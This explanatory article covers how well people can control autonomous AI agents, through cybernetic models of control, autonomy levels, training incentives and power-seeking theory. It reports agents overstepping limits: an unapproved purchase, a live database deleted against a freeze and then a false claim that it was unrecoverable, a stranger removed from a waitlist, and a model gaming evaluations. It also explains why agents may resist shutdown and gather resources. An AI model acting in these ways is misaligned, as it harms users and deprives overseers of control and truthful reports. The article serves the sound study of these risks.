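# Controllability of autonomous AI agents with broad access to resources

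## What an autonomous agent is and what it means to control one

An autonomous AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Most agents now in use run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Organisations use them to process documents, answer customers and write software. The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent's task and limits and is responsible for what it does. Controllability is how well people can predict, direct, correct and stop an agent in the conditions in which they use it. It depends heavily on the agent's resources, meaning anything that widens what the agent can do, such as money, computing power, passwords, accounts, data, or the help of people and other agents.

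### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available and observes the outcome. Under this definition, a system without that loop is not an agent.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find the cheapest box of printer paper that can arrive by Friday. The agent first gathers the request, the delivery address from its notes, and a list of available tools, including a web search and a browser. The model takes all this as input and outputs a search request as text. Because the model can only produce text, separate software called the harness runs the search and feeds the results back to the model as new input. The cheapest offer would take nine days to arrive, so the model's next output requests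 another shop's page. That shop shows delivery charges only at the checkout, so the agent adds a box to the basket, reads the total and compares prices. After a dozen rounds, it writes the manager a short answer and the loop ends. Nobody planned these steps in advance, because each one depended on what the previous page contained.

The harness runs the loop, executes the model's requests and manages what the agent remembers between steps. Defined this broadly, it includes what Reid and colleagues call the scaffold, the code that connects the model to tools and memory. The harness can also pause the loop to wait for a person's approval. The agent's autonomy, meaning how far it decides and acts without such approval, depends largely on how often the harness pauses. Chess engines and self-driving cars also have loops, as Reid and colleagues point out, but an agent built on a language model can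 use the same loop for almost any task on a computer.

### Executable and authorised actions

At the checkout page, the agent could buy the paper with one click. The manager asked only for a price, but the shop has the office credit card on file, so the purchase would go through.

The executable actions, E, are everything the agent is technically able to do at a given moment, given its model, tools, passwords and surroundings. The authorised actions, A, are everything the operator permits. Searching and comparing are in both sets. If an action is in A but not in E, such as opening a price list for which the agent has no password, the agent cannot take it and the task is merely left unfinished. The danger comes from E \ A, the actions the agent can take but the operator does not permit, such as buying the paper.

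*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can build a valid order to a broker although its authority excludes placing one. The paper also distinguishes both sets from the agent's role. An instruction to act as a research analyst affects what the model is likely to propose but removes nothing from E, whereas a broker account that rejects the agent's orders removes placing them. E can also change when the agent and the operator's wishes stay the same. An expired card removes the purchase from E, and a password in a shared file adds new actions.

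The printer paper example resembles a real case. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible steps such as buying goods. That training may have made an unapproved purchase less likely, but Operator was still able to make one.

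The Missing Boundary study, reviewed in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), tested when operators lose control of agents. It covered 1,800 agent runs and every combination of three factors: how much pressure the agent was under to reach its goal, how far the limits on it had degraded, and whether an unsafe action was available. The study counted control as lost only if the agent had an observable effect on the outside world. Such effects occurred only when the limits were degraded and the agent could carry out an unsafe action, and they stopped once the experimenters restored the limits. Pressure to reach the goal was not enough by itself. An operator can therefore try to prevent loss of control by maintaining the limits or by removing opportunities for unsafe action. However, the experimenters supplied those opportunities, so the study cannot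 settle what happens with agents that look for their own.

### Control as a loop

People control an agent through a loop of their own. They observe what it does, judge whether they want it, and intervene if they don't. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls these steps sensing, decision-making and intervention, and takes them from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines, organisms and societies. The office manager reads the agent's log, sees a box in the basket and removes the card from the shop's file. Sensing can fail because the log omits the basket, and intervention can fail because the manager removes the card a minute after the order is placed. Decision-making can fail because the manager knows too little. A manager who has never come across a shop that hides its delivery charges cannot tell a harmless basket from the start of an unauthorised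 purchase.

Safety engineers think of control in a similar way. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of their methods to AI. In this method, a controller keeps a system within certain bounds, and control is lost when the system leaves them. That can happen even when every component behaves as its designers intended, because the fault may lie in how the components interact.

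Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, treat controllability as a property of the AI system itself. They require that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain the system while it runs, and that it stays useful when nobody intervenes. The last condition rules out an agent that is easy to stop only because it does nothing.

How much an overseer can achieve depends on the range of responses available. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out this idea as the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The law states that the more kinds of trouble can arise, the more different responses a regulator needs. Chin and colleagues explain it with a thermostat, which cannot hold a room's temperature if its heater is too weak for a blizzard, or if its heater is powerful but its sensor takes only one reading a year. Similarly, a person who reads an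 agent's log each evening may learn of a problem too late to correct it.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as an inequality:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

V stands for variety, the number of distinguishable possibilities, measured in bits, where each added bit doubles the number. If there are eight kinds of disturbance (three bits) and an overseer has only two responses (one bit), at least two bits of variety get through, so there are at least four different outcomes where the overseer wanted one. K stands for buffering, which is whatever absorbs disturbances without anyone having to react. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems, can serve as a buffer. If it absorbs one bit, the minimum number of outcomes drops from four to two.

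People often quote a stronger version, in which the controller's variety must at least equal that of the disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this as a general rule because it ignores K. A bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it copes with a complicated environment. A stop switch is a similar exception. Its single response, halting the agent, can end many kinds of misbehaviour, as long as someone presses it in time and halting does no damage itself.

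### Four kinds of control

Stopping is the simplest command there is, and even so people can mean different things by it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses it to tell four kinds of control apart. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) a passenger says "Please stop the car!" to a self-driving car:

- Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
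- Under intention-based control it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Yampolskiy's own word for this kind is "aligned"; Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, renamed it to avoid confusion with alignment in general.
- Under delegated control the car waits for no command at all. It drives to the gym, on the estimate that a workout would do the passenger good.

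Each kind of control, from the first to the last, leaves more of the judgement to the car. Yampolskiy argues that throughout this range, more safety means less control. Literal obedience is dangerous because people give ambiguous, mistaken and sometimes malicious orders. A car that corrects bad orders protects its passenger better, but the passenger has less control over it. The two middle kinds trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither. "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both," he writes. He adds that explicit control cannot guarantee even obedience, because a machine given the order "Disobey!" violates it whatever it does.

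The paradox proves less than the trade-off does. It rules out a machine that obeys every possible command, but it leaves open whether a machine could always obey "stop", which does not refer to itself. The trade-off is real, though Yampolskiy measures it against a severe standard. He asks for both safety and control, with complete certainty, and he deliberately takes the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He allows that, under a weaker standard, people could trade some of a system's capability for some control, and that the result might be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

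Chin and colleagues offer a reason to think that delegation gives up less control than it seems to, which is that control exists at different levels. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive, even though it does not steer its trucks or decide how drivers unload them. Leaving those decisions to drivers may even help it deliver the parcels. The comparison holds for an AI agent only to the extent that its operator can notice and correct it when it starts to pursue a different goal, as the company can with a driver.

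### Alignment and control

An agent is aligned with someone if it pursues what that person intends. Alignment and control can each exist without the other.

The trip to the gym can be a case of alignment without control if the passenger wants to get fit and later approves of the detour. The car pursued the passenger's goal but gave the passenger no say in where it went. A shopping agent that has come to favour one supplier over the lowest price can be a case of control without alignment. It runs in a sandbox with no payment card, and a buyer checks every recommendation against other shops before ordering. The buyer can reject any result and switch the agent off. Uuk and colleagues accept that safety measures may keep an unaligned system under control in this way. They caution that the measures needed depend on the system's capability, and that researchers dispute whether any would suffice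 for a very capable one.

The sources seem to disagree about whether alignment is enough for control, mostly because they mean different things by "aligned". Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developer is enough, because a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable. They mean a system that robustly pursues everything its developers intend, which includes accepting correction if the developers intend that. Li and colleagues deny that aligned behaviour guarantees that anyone can stop a deployed agent. They mean models as companies train them today, the only kind operators have, which may behave well on average but still carry on when a stop order conflicts with the task.

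Different parties can also have different degrees of control over the same agent. When a model refuses a user's request because of its training, the developer is exercising control over it, and the user has to that extent less.

### Degrees of losing control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system. Official texts set different thresholds for it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, backed by more than 30 governments, requires that a system operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The European definition, read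 literally, covers this case, but the report's definition does not, because people regained control without difficulty.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They rank events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

| Grade | Harm | Containment | Example |
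|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below about $1.4 billion | Easy, at little or no cost | Operator's purchase; the wiped database |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible | An AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible | Impossible | Human extinction |

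The dollar figure is an American threshold for events of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into the bounded grade and four into the strict one. None is only a deviation, so Stix and colleagues treat deviation as falling short of loss of control proper. The scheme is weaker than its two axes suggest, because they used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence. An agent that does little damage but that nobody manages to remove has no clear place in it. They judged that no actual event had gone beyond deviation, but they did so in November 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which agents acted on real systems without permission.

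The grades describe how bad the result is. Loss of control can also be passive or active, a distinction that Uuk and colleagues take from the International AI Safety Report. In passive loss, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the results or because their competitors do the same, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss, the system itself works around or against oversight. Operator's purchase was at most a very mild case of active loss, because the agent skipped a request for consent but nothing suggests that it resisted correction.

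Neither route requires a superintelligence. Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably reach them, and they find that people already lose control in this sense to far less capable systems. For example, an Air Canada chatbot granted discounts against company policy, and courts receive so much AI-generated fake evidence that it hampers their work. This finding partly reflects how broad the definition is, since almost any tool that defeats its owner's purpose takes away some control. The court example is still instructive because it shows that people can lose control even when no AI resists them or gains power over the proceedings. In Ashby's terms, the variety of disturbances has outgrown the courts' capacity to respond.

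## What changes when a text generator becomes an agent

An agent is harder to control than a chatbot, even when both run on the same language model and receive the same request. If someone wants a place in a full fitness class, a chatbot can only reply in words, perhaps with advice to check for cancellations on the morning of the class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that an Australian man asked an agent to move him up the waiting list for such a class, and it removed a stranger from the list. The booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, so the agent could do this even though nobody had authorised it.

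A chatbot might have suggested the same trick, but the stranger would have kept the place unless the man decided to use it.

### Output becomes effect

A chatbot's output changes little until a person reads it and acts on it. That person may notice a mistake, and the provider can filter out a harmful sentence before anyone sees it. An agent's harness executes the output, including any mistakes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that arise when an agent carries out an otherwise reasonable plan. The most common is a wrong detail in a tool request, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer. A user can correct the recipient in a chatbot's draft before sending it, but when an agent makes the same error, a stranger has already received the message.

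An agent's actions also change what it encounters next. If it deletes a file by mistake early in a task, it will later find the file missing and work around the gap, so one error can alter the rest of the task.

### Effects that people cannot undo

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He ordered a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it then deleted the app's live database. By SaaStr's account, the database held records of 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

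The freeze existed only as an instruction. The app used one database for both testing and live data, the agent had direct access to it, and Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. After Lemkin's order, the agent was therefore no longer authorised to delete data but could still do so.

Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. This was false, and Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it manually. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* notes that the false statement delayed the recovery. SaaStr calls the statement an attempt at concealment, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have been guessing. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is also weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible story about an action whatever caused it.

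So the deletion turned out to be reversible, but Lemkin nearly gave up on data he could still recover. PocketOS, a startup, was less lucky in April 2026, when a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted both the company's live data and its backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that the hosting provider kept both on the same storage volume and let a single command erase it without confirmation. PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand.

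Whether people can undo an agent's action depends on both the action and its surroundings. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework developed mainly at the oil company ExxonMobil, compares two agents. One commits changes to a code repository, which keeps earlier versions that people can restore. The other sends commands to an industrial chemical process, which people cannot return to its earlier state.

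### Memory, intermediate steps and review

An error in a chat often ends with the conversation, but an agent keeps notes, files and histories between steps and sometimes between tasks, so an error can come back later as input. An agent can also lose information it needs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's history grows too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. Li, Fung and colleagues warn that the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The agent then continues towards its goal without that limit, even if nobody has attacked it and its goal has not changed.

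An agent's operator usually specifies a result and lets the agent decide how to achieve it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured this division in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each instruction led to about ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred.

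This leaves users a lot to review. Claude Code wrote an average of 2,400 words after each instruction, or nearly 10,000 words over a typical session of about four instructions. A chatbot's user sees everything in the answer, but an agent's result may look fine even though one of the steps behind it was unacceptable. The man on the waiting list could see that he had moved up, but he would have had to read the agent's log to learn why. People whom the study rated as experts had more to review after each instruction, because they set off 12 actions at a time, compared with five for novices.

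### How small risks add up

Long tasks give an agent more chances to overstep. Let p be the chance that a single step goes out of bounds, meaning that the agent takes an unauthorised action. The chance that a step stays within bounds is 1 − p. If the steps are independent, the chance that all n of them stay within bounds is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Steps (n) | Chance of at least one breach if p = 0.1% |
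|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

To keep the risk over 1,000 steps to 1%, an operator would need p to be about 0.001%, a hundred times lower. The same arithmetic applies to a short task that many agents run many times.

Real steps are not independent, so the same average p is compatible with a wide range of probabilities that a run contains a breach. If p averages 0.1% over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one breach in a run could be as low as 0.1%, if one run in 1,000 has a breach at every step and the others have none, or as high as 100%, if every run has exactly one.

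If breaches cluster in certain tasks, fewer runs contain one. Suppose that one task in ten contains a trap that raises p to 1%, and that p is zero on the other nine. The average is still 0.1%, but only about 10% of 1,000-step runs contain a breach, compared with the 63% the formula predicts. However, an agent given the trapped task will almost certainly fall into the trap, and running it again won't help. Agents' successes and failures do cluster by task in this way. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. These were failures to complete the task rather than breaches of a limit, but a misunderstanding provoked by the task could cause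 either.

Other effects raise the risk. The formula assumes that p stays constant, but p may rise during a run because a summary drops an instruction or the permitted routes have all failed. If p is 0.1% for the first 500 steps and 1% for the next 500, the chance of a breach is over 99%. Reid and colleagues add that early errors in a long plan compound over every later step. One breach can also lead to others, for example when a password the agent should not have used opens further systems. This increases the total harm, though not the chance of a first breach.

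When an agent makes a mistake, a person may stop the run, or the agent may notice a failed test and repair the mistake itself. Repair reduces the lasting damage only if the action was reversible.

### Why training rewards finishing

A language model first learns from text by predicting the next word at each point in a passage. Training adjusts the model to make the word that actually followed more likely. The model therefore gets feedback on every word, and the passage doesn't have to achieve anything.

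In reinforcement learning, the model runs as an agent on a task, such as repairing a program, and may take hundreds of actions. A checker then scores the whole attempt by its result, for instance by running the program's tests, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in planning and tool use to this kind of training. It works best in software, where a computer can check the result quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work.

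In the simplest version, the adjustment to the model's parameters θ after one attempt is proportional to:

R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gives action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ is the direction to change θ in order to raise the logarithm of that probability. R is the score of the whole attempt, and it multiplies every term in the sum. Suppose R is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training on a passing attempt of 200 actions makes all 200 more likely, even if one of them read a file that was off limits. If the agent stops and reports that it lacks permission, the attempt scores 0, the same as a failed repair. Many practical methods also subtract the average score of other attempts at the task, so if some of those succeed, the attempt that stopped gets a negative score and stopping becomes less likely.

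Developers can change the scoring to deduct points for overstepping or award them for asking at the right moment. Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. But the checker must then recognise an overstep, which is harder than running tests. When it fails to, training can encourage reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend.

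### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they do without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels for automated driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role. The paper illustrates the scale with a request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy, and the model, its tools and the computer it runs on are the same at every level.

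| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and researches; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | The user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and researches, and consults the user on direction and sources | The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly |
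| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except in specified risky situations | The user approves or refuses in those situations |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone | The user can watch and, in an emergency, shut it down |

"Operator" has a narrow meaning in this scale: a user who directs the work step by step.

Zheng and colleagues use a similar scale and describe how failures change along it. When a person supervises each step, the typical failure is an unwanted action that somebody can still catch. When people only set goals and limits in advance, failures more often come from mistakes in those goals or limits, and the agent's actions may be irreversible. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the levels where people supervise the agent or do the work themselves.

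### How long and how independently agents work

METR measures the difficulty of the tasks that agents can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, records how long the successful attempts take, and runs each agent about six times on every task. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time t that a human expert needs:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

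β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. A horizon of 12 hours means the agent is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert 12 hours. It doesn't mean the agent works unattended for 12 hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

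METR puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. Its first estimate for the model was 14.5 hours, which it lowered after finding a statistical mistake. The mistake had inflated the results of recent models more than those of earlier ones, according to METR's post on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

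METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often exploited bugs in the tests or used strategies that the tasks disallowed. The estimate is 11.3 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust and regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. As of October 2026, Metavert listed no estimates for newer frontier models. The spread for Sol also matters for control, since much of the model's apparent success on the longest tasks depended on breaking the rules.

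Everyday use looks much tamer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. In its study, Anthropic interprets this as people no longer checking every action beforehand and instead watching for trouble. It acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more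 correction.

The change may reduce safety less than it seems to, because approval is often a formality. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the requests, and warns that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. Many of the accepted actions were presumably harmless, so the figure alone does not show how many harmful ones people let through.

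Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool requests from agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of requests on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of this size. The data cover a single company's models up to early 2026, and half of the requests concerned software, where work is unusually easy to test and review.

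### Whether autonomy is only a setting

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple job. Zheng and colleagues point out that companies treat employees the same way, since someone may be able to do a task and still need permission. On this view, the people who build and deploy an agent choose how autonomous it is, and better models need not reduce anyone's control.

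Anthropic's data partly support this. The longest turns grew steadily, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that users' trust and product design mattered as well as capability. METR's rising horizons aren't evidence against it, because they measure only capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, finds that most evaluations of autonomy have the same limitation.

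But an agent can act with more autonomy than its designers chose. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator at level 2, where the user can take over at any time, yet it made the purchase described earlier without the consent that OpenAI had trained it to seek. This doesn't contradict their definition, which concerns how far an agent is designed to work without its user.

Models also differ in how often they exceed their limits. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did. If the conditions were otherwise the same, the difference comes from the models rather than deployers' choices. This is OpenAI's own result on one kind of overstep,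 so it doesn't show that Astra respects limits in general.

Models can reduce their own autonomy too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises.

The claim that autonomy is a setting therefore holds best where software enforces it. After its agent deleted Lemkin's database, Replit separated test databases from live ones and restricted the agent to the test databases by default. This protection works even if the model ignores an instruction. Lemkin's eleven warnings relied on the model obeying them, as does any approval rule that exists only as an instruction.

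## Why agents with different goals would all gather resources

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. An agent that transcribes old letters and an agent that looks for cheap printer paper have unrelated final goals, but more computing time could help both, and neither can finish if someone switches it off halfway. If the thesis is true, an operator cannot make an agent safe just by giving it a harmless task, because almost any task could give the agent a reason to expand what it can do.

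### The argument premise by premise

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also try to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more of them. It would do these things even if nobody programmed it to be greedy or to value survival. Omohundro assumes only that the system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it runs on a neural network or a theorem prover.

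Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes these drives as tendencies that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of many other things they want, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to file them.

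Bostrom lists five convergent subgoals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. He combines them with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. A very intelligent agent might care only about calculating the digits of pi. On this view, people cannot assume that an intelligent agent will have good goals, but they can still predict some of its subgoals without knowing its final goal.

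For a particular agent to seek a particular resource, five things have to be true:

| Premise | Concerns | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a final goal that extends into the future | Goals | It values only its present step |
| The resource would advance that goal, and nothing else the agent values outweighs the gain | Goals | It has a strong aversion to gaining power |
| The agent can recognise that the resource would help and plan how to get it | Planning ability | It never connects the password with the task |
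| The agent chooses what best serves its goal | Planning ability | It follows habits that ignore the goal |
| The resource is within reach at a cost below its benefit | Opportunity | Rivals hold it, or fetching it takes longer than the task |

The convergence thesis adds that these premises hold for a wide range of goals and situations.

An agent with a small task might still gather resources. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check would add less value than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking carried no penalty and no alternative had a higher expected value. Even a small penalty for computing time would eventually outweigh the value of another check.

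The premise that an agent chooses what best serves its goal can also be disputed. Omohundro supports it with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste resources, and others can exploit such inconsistencies for profit. A system that improves itself would therefore remove them and end up maximising expected utility, which is the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Bostrom replies that an agent that never meets an exploiter loses little by being inconsistent, and may save effort.

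Bostrom also says that agents may not find resources worth the effort if they lack easy ways to acquire or use them, or if they compete with others of similar power. His most dramatic prediction, expansion through the reachable universe, is for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. An office agent is in a very different position, but picking up a password from a shared file may take it almost no effort.

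### Task needs and a general preference for power

If the agent that looks for printer paper finds a price list it cannot open, it might search the office's shared files for a password because its current task requires one. This is task-driven acquisition. The agent might instead collect every password it comes across because passwords tend to be useful. That would be general power-seeking, a preference for positions from which the agent could achieve more, whatever its goal.

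If an agent wants a password only to get a price list, the operator can remove its reason to search by supplying the list, choosing another task or ending the job. These steps are not enough if the agent gathers passwords generally. Both kinds of behaviour may still be instrumental, since an agent with a long, open-ended goal has good reason to prepare for needs it cannot yet foresee.

Omohundro's basic reasoning most directly supports task-driven acquisition, which requires only that some resource would help with one of the agent's goals and that the agent notices this. The argument for general power-seeking also requires that the same resources help with most goals, and help enough to be worth acquiring. Mathematical work on instrumental convergence examines parts of that claim.

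### A mathematical definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a formal theory for a standard model called a Markov decision process. The model consists of:

- a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the chosen action
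- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state

The agent values a reward t steps ahead γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher total of discounted rewards.

V*(s) is the total that an optimal policy earns from state s. It measures how well the agent could do from there under one reward function. To measure power, Turner and colleagues average over many reward functions:

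POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The fraction in front converts a total over time into an average per step. A state has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well, on average, under many reward functions.

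Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to one permanent outcome, S. Staying on lets the agent later choose one of three other permanent outcomes, A, B or C. Nobody knows the reward function, so we treat the rewards as independent draws from one continuous distribution.

A patient agent will spend nearly all its time in its final state, so the reward at the junction hardly matters and the agent heads for the best of the four outcomes. Each outcome's reward is drawn in the same way and ties have probability zero, so each outcome has a 1/4 chance of being the best, and the best is on the "stay on" side with probability 3/4. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99%.

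The junction also has more POWER than S. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a single draw averages 1/2, so S has a POWER of 1/2. The largest of three draws averages 3/4, so the junction has a POWER of 3/4. This equals the probability above only by coincidence, because that probability is 3/4 for every continuous distribution, whereas POWER depends on the distribution.

The result depends on the agent caring about later rewards. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward at S with the reward at the junction. Each is equally likely to be higher, so the chance that the agent prefers to stay on is 1/2.

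### The symmetry behind the theorem

The example assumes independent rewards, but the theorem doesn't. It relies on a symmetry in the environment. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach, such as remaining in one state or going round a cycle. The theorem has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′. In other words, some relabelling that swaps states in pairs turns every outcome in D′ into one in D.
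- The outcomes in D and D′ share no states with the other long-run outcomes that could be uniquely best under some reward function.

Among all possible rearrangements of any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour D over D′ as the reverse, for an agent that maximises its average reward over time. If D also has an extra outcome that could be uniquely best, then for some reward functions, more rearrangements favour D than favour D′.

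In the example, D is {A, B, C} and D′ is {S}. Swapping S with A turns D′ into part of D, so the conditions hold. If the four outcomes have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to arrange them. Six put the 4 on S, and the other 18 make staying on optimal. The same count applies to any four different rewards.

Turner and colleagues apply the theory to the video game Pac-Man. They keep the rules of movement but vary the reward function, which need not resemble the game's usual score. If a ghost catches the player immediately, only one "game over" state remains, while survival leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death. Real environments are often similar, because a system that has shut down usually has fewer options than one still running.

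The theorem is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. It concerns where an agent ends up, not the route it takes. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions. They prove nothing about money or computing power as such, and only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

"Most" also has a special meaning here, because the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that it may be hard to find a reward function that avoids harmful power-seeking. Their result supports the claim that agents tend to seek power across possible goals, provided that the agents are optimal and their environment has the right symmetry. It does not provide a probability that a particular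 commercial agent will behave this way.

### From optimal policies to trained networks

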